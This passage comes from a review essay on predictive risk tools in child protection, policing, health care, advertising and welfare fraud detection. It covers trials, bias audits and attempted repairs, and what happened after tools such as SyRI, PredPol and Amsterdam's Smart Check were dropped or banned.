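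In interviews, screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool couldn't take into account. The county objected that the 20-point figure was hypothetical because nobody had intended the tool to decide alone. That is true, but the figure shows what the county would risk by relying on the tool more. It doesn't show whether the tool widened the racial disparity, because screeners also investigated Black families more often before they had it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites two evaluations that used something like a before-and-after comparison and found that racial disparities in intervention narrowed with algorithmic support. The evidence on children's welfare was less clear.

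Screeners also caught some of the tool's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that, during the technical glitch that gave some families wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry that officials will follow any score they are shown, but less reassuring about the tool, since staff made better decisions in these cases by disregarding it.

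### A child-protection trial that found a benefit

Grimon and Mills ran the trial that gives supporters of the tools their best evidence. It covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, and used a tool from the designers of Allegheny's. The county's teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, often within minutes. The trial randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

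The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's choices about whom to investigate could not distort as they do child-welfare records. Children whose teams had access to the scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of six kinds of visit, including injuries and preventable emergencies, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children the county later placed in foster care and those it did not.

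The county investigated about as many families as before, around 30% of those reported, but chose them better. It did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores, and the highest-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than their counterparts in the control group. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they spent more time on what had recently changed at home. The tool had no access to the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Grimon and Mills calculate that investigating families based on the scores alone would probably have worked less well, and would have put more Hispanic and low-income families under scrutiny.

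The result is encouraging but statistically fragile. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a change in the index at least this large in about one trial in 22. Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how they would combine them. Several of the separate reductions were statistically significant only when Grimon and Mills left out children who entered late in the trial. Their study was also part of a research programme that the tool's lead designer helps to run, although they used hospital data that the designers had no access to.

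The trial also included too few Black children to test the charge against Allegheny. Only 3.6% of the children, or about 170, were recorded as Black. Teams that could see the scores investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, with no clear increase in harm, but Grimon and Mills urge caution about so small a group. Oregon had dropped a similar tool in 2022 over concerns about bias, and its officials could not have learned whether they were right from a trial in a county that is 92% white.

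Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial in another child-protection agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in who was investigated. They could not tell whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted their trial, and they assigned the tool to teams by the day, so a family in the control group could move to the tool group the next time someone reported it.

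Social workers and Dane County's bail court both received a summary of records they could largely have looked up themselves. But the social workers had only minutes to read a long family history, and an investigation can uncover a danger and lead to help. The Dane County judge, by contrast, saw a short list of facts about a defendant's record, and bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour.

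### Police patrols and Chicago's list

Police in Los Angeles took part in the best-known trial of predictive policing, which George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. In three of the city's police divisions, officers received a daily map of small squares to patrol. An algorithm chose the squares on randomly selected days, and a crime analyst chose them on the others. The algorithm modeled crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the risk of others nearby. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

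The algorithm's squares contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. When officers patrolled them, crime fell by an average of 7.4%, while patrols of the analysts' squares had no statistically significant effect. But the 7.4% figure comes from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares, and the experiment randomly assigned only the maps, not the patrol time. Officers may have had more time to patrol on quiet days, when crime would have been low anyway. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in PredPol, which sold the software.

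A 2018 follow-up by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested between days when patrols followed the algorithm and days when they followed the analysts. This result is relevant to the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated with Oakland's drug records, but doesn't refute it, because the trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report. And if the analysts were already sending officers to the same neighbourhoods as the algorithm, equal arrest patterns would show only that the software was no worse than the old practice.

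Other trials have been less favourable. The research organisation RAND evaluated one in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2014 and found no significant reduction in property crime, though commanders had not followed the plan consistently. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues sent marked cars, unmarked cars or no extra cars to squares that software had picked. Property crime in the squares with marked cars was 31% lower than expected, but so few crimes happen in any one square that the result was not statistically significant. The trial tested whether police cars deter crime in predicted squares, so it could not show that the software picked squares better than an officer would.

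In 2013, Chicago's police made a list of 426 residents whom an algorithm rated most likely to shoot someone or be shot, based largely on whether police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND compared these people with similar residents who were not on the list. Being on the list did not change a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or homicide, and the list did not change the city's homicide rate. But people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

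The RAND researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting, although the programme was meant partly to protect people. Commanders had given officers little guidance on what to do with the names. People were not put on the list at random, so part of the difference could come from risks that the researchers could not match. The police also replied that RAND had evaluated an early version and that later ones were more accurate, but even with a more accurate list, officers would still have needed guidance on how to protect the people on it.

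### A trial that would settle more

In nearly all these studies, officials followed only some of the advice, and the results depended heavily on what actions they could take. A trial that compares a score with no score cannot separate these causes. A more useful trial would divide courts into several groups. Some would receive nothing, some the score alone, and some the score with a recommendation, so that researchers could test Albright's explanation directly. Others would receive no score but follow a simple written rule, such as releasing everyone charged with a minor offence and sending court reminders by text message.

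Researchers should assign whole courtrooms to these groups, so that no judge sees scores in one case and has to forget about them in the next. A trial that assigned defendants individually would need about 7,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new arrests from 27% to 25%. That is several times as many as in the Dane County interim data, and assigning courtrooms would require still more defendants, as well as many judges. Researchers should also follow the courts for at least five years, since Kentucky's early gains had largely faded by then, and should count lost jobs and days in jail as well as crimes.

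Part of this work is under way. The Dane County researchers have run trials elsewhere and plan to report combined results. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing. Because these judges don't see the defendant, they have less information beyond what the score uses, so a good score should help them more than it helped judges in Dane County.

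But Utah's trial, like Dane County's, compared judges who had the score with judges who didn't. The campaigners against pretrial tools propose releasing most people without a score and holding a prompt hearing, with a defence lawyer, for the rest. A court that assigned some courtrooms to that procedure and others to the PSA would find out whether using the score prevents enough harm to justify the detentions it leads to.

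## Whether biased tools have been repaired in practice

Trials can show that a tool treats some people worse than others. Advocates of repair say its owner can then correct it, while abolitionists expect the correction to fail or to miss the real problem. Few owners have let outsiders follow a repair attempt closely. The best-documented attempts involve a health score sold by the American company Optum, advertising on Meta's platforms, and a welfare-fraud model built by the city of Amsterdam.

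### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Optum's product, Impact Pro, predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

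In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

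The software did not use race. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

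They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

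Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. The lower spending figure matters only if the hospital's main aim is to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because the test counted chronic conditions, which the index was partly designed to predict. The records also include only diagnosed conditions, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

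### From a successful test to patient care

The 84% reduction came from a test on past data, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a future version. Optum publicly called their conclusions "misleading", according to Healthcare Finance News. It said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of each patient was the most important.

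Obermeyer and colleagues had already examined how doctors used the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. Doctors had therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020) summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found similar bias in multiple algorithms at hospitals across the country. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied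 "remain in use today". Obermeyer did not name them, so the testimony doesn't show whether Optum ever released the corrected score.

Correcting a biased tool may not change patients' care, even when hospitals adopt the correction. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* describes a new formula for estimating kidney function that reclassified Black patients into more severe stages of disease. The researchers found no meaningful change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists after its introduction.

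### Evening out who sees an advertisement

Meta's software chooses who sees each advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, which can skew the audience for housing advertisements by race or sex even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone. To resolve the US Justice Department's allegations of discrimination, Meta agreed in 2022 to build and use a *Variance Reduction System* to correct this in housing advertisements.

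The system starts with the users an advertiser is trying to reach and calculates each group's share of all the advertisements they have recently seen on Meta (E). It compares this with the group's share of the views of the advertisement in question (D). The *variance* is half the sum of the differences:

V = ½ × Σ |E − D|

If men account for 50% of views in general but only 40% of the views of one advertisement, the variance by sex is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the general split. The system adjusts how much it bids to show the advertisement to particular users, then measures again. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and no more than 10% by race for 81% of them.

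Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying the same advertisement twice and labelling only one copy as housing, which switched the correction on. They chose subjects that Meta's software was likely to skew, such as golf and hair products. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% for the uncorrected copy and below 10% for the corrected one. The researchers estimated Meta's benchmark from the average results of the corrected copies, which makes those copies look closer to it. But the effect was also visible without a benchmark in the results for a hair advertisement, where Black users accounted for 60–65% of views of the uncorrected copy and 43–44% of views of the corrected one.

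Across 36 pairs, the corrected copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it, an effect known as *levelling down*. Imana and colleagues usually reached more people in every group by dividing the budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The loss therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

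Some of the weaknesses are in the settlement itself. Because it counts views instead of people, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives a tiny campaign as much weight as a huge one. In a sample of political advertisements, exempting the largest 19% would have left out 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues showed that the settlement would permit this, but they did not show that Meta does it.

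Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which no settlement sets a target. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, Black users still accounted for 55–60% of views. This test used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences, but it suggests the legal target had made a difference.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

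In Amsterdam, staff check each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. With the childcare benefits scandal in mind, the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

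The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam followed nearly all the standard advice. Staff could see how the model reached its scores. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. The city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and gave the reporters several versions of the model.

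It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes people on benefits and their advocates. At the council's urging, the city dropped some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered scoring everyone disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

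Amsterdam considered its model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this definition with others, using the city's figures for its first model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
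| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. By the city's measure, in the second row, it was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the gap was smaller than in the third row. Closing the gap in the second row would not have closed the gap in the third. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

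The city tested the first model on recent applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. The data scientists count each non-Western case with a problem as five-sixths of a case and each one without as one and a quarter, and they swap these weights for Western cases. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 cases with problems and 50 without, so the model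 is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of error.

On the past applications, the reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting had widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and had made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

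### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was little or no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

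Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, whereas Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. If the model replaced the caseworkers' check, the city could compare its results only with caseworkers' earlier ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases in its training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate how many ordinary applicants need investigating. The city could have dealt with this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

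The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The rate for women would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged many more people than this, the same percentage gap would be less likely to be due to chance.

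Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

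### Opposite conclusions from the same bias

Amsterdam's officials and the Participation Council disagreed about the model before anyone had measured its bias. Ziosi and Pruss (2024) studied a similar disagreement in Chicago in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewing 18 people about a crime-prediction model. University of Chicago researchers had published the model in 2022, but no police force had deployed it. The researchers had modelled crimes and arrests separately and found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, while in poorer areas arrests fell. They concluded that overstretched police were putting wealthy areas first, and suggested sending patrols where the need was greatest.

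Some academics interviewed also saw deciding where to send patrols as a problem. One said that poor neighbourhoods were both over-policed and under-policed. A police officer who was interested in using the technology denied any bias, arguing that officers went where the data showed crime. But the leader of an organisation for people returning from prison said nobody should use such a tool, because it could never be neutral. One research group had applied the method to the police by building a model from complaints about officers' misconduct. Several community organisers attributed the bias to segregation and wanted investment in neighbourhoods instead of better-placed patrols.

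Only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the model, and Ziosi and Pruss oppose such tools, so the study can't show how common each view is. It does show why a finding of bias may not settle what to do. Someone who concludes from the arrest figures that poor areas need more patrols must also believe that patrols make residents safer. One organiser thought the police were there to enforce the law, not to deter crime. Research on how patrols affect residents could narrow that disagreement, but measuring the model's bias more precisely could not.

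### Faults that an owner can correct

Optum's score had the wrong target, but few people disputed its purpose. Doctors and patients wanted extra care to go to the sickest people, and diagnoses recorded sickness better than bills did. Obermeyer concluded that researchers should find and fix such faults, and told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that medicine needs AI to manage its millions of variables.

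Amsterdam had no better target for training its model. The model learned from investigators' past judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these judgements were subjective. Reweighting changed how much each judgement counted, but it could not identify which ones were wrong.

The city also corrected its model once, on old cases, and then used it on new people. Meta's system measures each advertisement while it runs and keeps adjusting, so it can respond when the audience changes. A welfare office would find this hard to copy, because it learns that a flag was wrong only by investigating someone who did nothing wrong. It also learns nothing about errors in unflagged applications unless it checks some of them.

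Optum's corrected score and Amsterdam's corrected model both did well on past data. Amsterdam's problems appeared only when the city used its model, and Optum's score has no published live trial, so it is too early to say that Optum's repair succeeded where Amsterdam's failed. Optum's score might do better in use because its builders removed a known cause of the bias, while Amsterdam's builders compensated for a gap whose cause they had not established.

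### What would change minds about Amsterdam

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project shows that following every recommendation for responsible AI cannot fix a fundamentally bad idea. He had warned that correcting for migration background could leave migrant women worse off, and that the same problem would recur for ever smaller groups. He also objected to judging citizens by behaviour that nobody can predict. That objection applies less to Smart Check than to COMPAS, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained an error, which an investigator could check.

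People who favour repair can point out that the testing worked, since the city found the bias, published it and stopped after a short pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, notes that stopping also meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold software to a higher standard. Good testing is a reason to trust the city's procedures, but it doesn't show that another year would have produced a usable model.

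The city could answer that with a longer trial. It could raise the threshold, assign applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, and have investigators check a random sample of the applications that neither flagged. If the bias kept changing direction, or the model still found no more errors per investigation than caseworkers, supporters of repair should give up on Smart Check. If similar trials failed in several cities, that would count against correcting fraud models in general.

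The same trial could matter to some opponents. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said members had wanted to know whether the model was to their advantage or disadvantage. If the model halved the number of honest applicants under investigation without placing a heavier burden on any group, the council's argument about proportionality would be weaker. That result would not persuade someone who believes the state should never use a score to single out welfare applicants. De Zwart's alternative was an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also have to make estimates about individuals, but in order to offer them money.

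## What happened after tools were abandoned or banned

When Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot, caseworkers went back to checking welfare applications themselves, although the city's own tests had found that caseworkers were biased too. Supporters of predictive tools expect agencies that drop them to return to human judgement. Many abolitionists worry that the agency will adopt a similar tool under another name. They still want the tool gone, because removing it spares some people harm immediately and makes room for a better practice. To find out who is right, researchers would have to follow the people affected after a tool is dropped, and hardly anyone has done so.

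### How campaigns against tools succeed

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to stop organisations using an algorithm. The cases range from police forecasts to chatbots, and 16 took place outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms when the paper was written.

The researchers divide the campaigns into six phases. In *discovery*, outsiders learn that a tool exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had tried out crime forecasts for more than a year before a public report revealed the trial. In *diagnosis*, critics collect evidence, and in *dissemination* they publicise it. *Dialogue* is the argument with the tool's owner, who may deny the problem. The owner, a court or a legislature then reaches a *decision* to repair the tool, keep it or end it. In *death*, the owner winds the tool down and people seek redress. Campaigns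 often skip a phase or return to an earlier one.

Consumer products were dropped fastest, because their users could see the problem and complain. People scored by a government may not know that the score exists. Critics also had more success when they could study a tool before its launch. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers estimated how a proposed formula would change home care for 1,200 patients, working with nurses who filled in the patients' assessments.

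Agencies found it harder to drop a tool when other work depended on it. A state that allocates care by formula must first train people to do it another way, whereas a charity can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon. Lawsuits were slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut care budgets.

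The 24 successes out of 40 are not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation and searched in English, so they probably missed campaigns that failed with little publicity. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it, so PredPol counts as abandoned although dozens of American police forces had contracts for it. They studied how tools ended but did not measure whether the people affected were better off.

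### Why governments cancel their systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which looked only at governments, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Half were already in use when officials stopped them. Officials pre-emptively banned another 18, many of them face recognition systems.

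The table gives the most common reasons. A system could have several.

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |

Doubts about effectiveness contributed to officials' decisions to drop tools more than twice as often as concerns about privacy and fairness did. That supports the tactic of Wang and colleagues, who ask whether a tool works as its seller claims instead of demanding a new justice system. Officials may also find it easier to admit that a product failed than that it discriminated.

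Illinois's child-protection agency stopped using a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the tool had estimated at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury for more than 4,100 children, but had not flagged some children who later died.

But if agencies mostly cancel tools that don't work, and lose nothing by doing so, their experience is little evidence of what would happen if they dropped one that did work. Giving up useful predictions could leave more people hurt, and a list of cancelled systems contains few such cases.

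### Harm that outlasts a tool

In August 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, England's exam regulator adjusted teachers' grades with a formula that relied partly on each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades, and after protests the government withdrew it within days. In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Upol Ehsan and colleagues studied students and teachers in Bangladesh who had gone through a similar process with British exams. They found that the harm continued after the exam boards dropped the algorithm. *Imprint* is their word for the changes in infrastructure, working practices and social norms that a withdrawn algorithm leaves behind. The teachers, for example, had already ranked their pupils against one another to supply the algorithm's data.

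Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a tool after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. The exam boards did replace the grades, but the researchers knew of no employer that went back to the résumés its software had rejected. Few owners paid compensation, and none in the sample paid for non-financial harm. Dropping a pretrial score also does nothing for a defendant who has already lost a job while in jail.

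The product may also survive. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's technology.

### Los Angeles after predictive policing

Los Angeles police ended LASER, a program that scored individuals, in April 2019. A fifth of the people it labelled "chronic offenders" had no earlier arrests or police contact, according to Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*. The police dropped PredPol a year later. Chief Michel Moore had earlier said that eliminating it would put officers at a disadvantage, Courthouse News reported. When he ended it, he cited its cost during the pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*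 (2020), and did not concede the campaigners' case against it.

In the month PredPol ended, the police announced a replacement called Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. The department's guidebook, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), describes how analysts pick out "Neighborhood Engagement Areas", places with crime and little community engagement over the past year. The analysts use software from the data company Palantir and "algorithm-generated density maps" of property crime. Supervisors can track officers' locations to check that they spend enough time in the chosen areas.

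One method in the guidebook, *kernel density estimation*, places a small bump on the map at the site of each recorded crime and adds the bumps together:

density at x = Σ K(distance from x to crime i)

K is large when a crime happened close to x and shrinks with distance. The map describes past crimes, but a commander who sends patrols to its peaks is using it as a forecast. PredPol's model worked in much the same way but gave recent crimes more weight.

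The new framework differs from the old programmes in other ways. Hackman and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive policing can leave neighbourhoods feeling over-policed, and they give a large role to youth programmes and partnerships with residents. They say analysts will use only four kinds of data about each crime, such as its type and location, but their list has a fifth entry, "any other necessary elements", which can include information about suspects. The city seems to have abandoned two products but kept using records of past crime to choose where to patrol.

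Nobody knows how the change affected crime or residents. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* had already reported the lack of evidence while the software was in use. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed predictions for 38 agencies, but only one agency gave reporters more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted areas. Without records of whether patrols followed the predictions, researchers can't work out what changed when the predictions stopped. The pandemic also began at about the same time as the change and disrupted crime and policing.

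By 2026 the dispute in Los Angeles had moved on to automatic plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and log their number plates. These cameras don't make predictions themselves, but predictive tools can use their records. In July the city's police commission approved the suspension of Flock Safety's cameras, pending more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). In September a new plate-reader pilot won approval while a deal with Axon went to the city council, *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reports. Campaigners are now turning to real-time crime centres, police hubs that collect such data, according to Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026).

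### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

The Dutch state used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records from different public bodies and flag people for possible benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation sued the state. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* summarises the judgment.

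Johnson and colleagues say SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of poor residents, but the court did not mention false accusations in its summary. It objected to the law "in its current form", so a government could try to satisfy the judges by disclosing more while keeping risk scores. Amsterdam continued developing Smart Check after the ruling and published much of the kind of information that the state had kept secret about SyRI.

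The ruling ended SyRI's legal basis, and the government did not appeal. But SyRI later resurfaced in the Netherlands, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. A new data-pooling law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", came into force in March 2025. The nickname is only partly fair. The law lets public bodies combine data about individuals, but it is not a general system for checking people on benefits. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, under what Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) calls strict conditions.

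There appears to be no study of whether residents of the neighbourhoods SyRI targeted faced fewer investigations after the ruling. The benefit may have been small, since *De Volkskrant*, a Dutch newspaper, reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud. The ruling could still have spared many people the intrusion of having their records combined and searched.

### Oregon and Arkansas find replacements

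Staff at Oregon's child-abuse hotline had used a screening score for four years when the Associated Press published an investigation of Allegheny County's similar tool in April 2022. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the state's human services department about racial bias, and within two weeks of the article the department decided to stop using its own tool. Staff switched to Structured Decision Making, a system of standard questions and written rules that many American child-protection agencies use.

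Parents can understand a written rule more easily than a score, but the rule can still be hard on poor families if it treats signs of poverty as signs of neglect. There seems to be no published comparison of which families Oregon investigated, or how many children were hurt, before and after the change. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when social workers could see a score. Dropping Oregon's tool may have left some children less safe if it had helped staff as much, but dropping it was a gain if it had drawn more attention to Black families without helping staff find danger. Oregon kept no comparison group that could show which happened.

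Campaigners and lawyers documented the withdrawal of Arkansas's home-care algorithm unusually well, although it made no forecasts and so falls outside the usual definition of a predictive tool. Nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid needed. In 2016 the state began using a formula to sort people into groups and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost a large part of their care, and officials could not explain why. During the legal fight, it emerged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy.

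A state court struck the system down, and officials had to find another method quickly. In a later settlement the state paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others received nothing. The organisation that designed the algorithm did not have to pay and could still supply it to others.

From 2019, Arkansas used a new assessment, run by Optum, and a table that sets a number of minutes for each task, such as bathing. It did not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. Someone who loses time can at least look up the task in the table and dispute the entry. But under either method, people only get the care that the state will pay for, and saving money was one of the reasons for the original formula.

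### Bail reform with and without scores

California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk scores, but voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020. The bail industry opposed the law to protect its business. Human Rights Watch also wanted to end cash bail, but opposed the law because of the risk scores. Cash bail stayed, which is the outcome supporters of risk scores warn about when campaigners reject an imperfect reform.

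Illinois ended cash bail in September 2023 without making risk scores central to the new system. Courts now release most defendants before trial. To detain someone, prosecutors must file a petition and, at a hearing with a defence lawyer present, prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is a danger or likely to flee. A claim of danger must rest on specific facts of the case. These rules resemble those that 119 American organisations called for in 2018.

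Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that in the first year of the reform, jail populations fell by about 14% in Cook County and other urban areas and by about 25% in rural counties. Courts issued warrants for missed appearances in about 15% of cases, compared with 17% the year before, which is evidence against the fear that people released without bail would not come to court. Crime also fell, but it was falling across the country, so the drop shouldn't be credited to the reform.

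Illinois still allows judges to consult risk scores, though a score can't be the only reason for detaining someone. The state's experience is therefore evidence that a court system can reduce detention by changing its rules on who may be detained and what prosecutors must prove. It can't show whether judges would do better or worse without scores, because many judges still have them. Comparing Illinois counties that use scores heavily with otherwise similar counties that ignore them would be more useful.

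### What the legal bans cover

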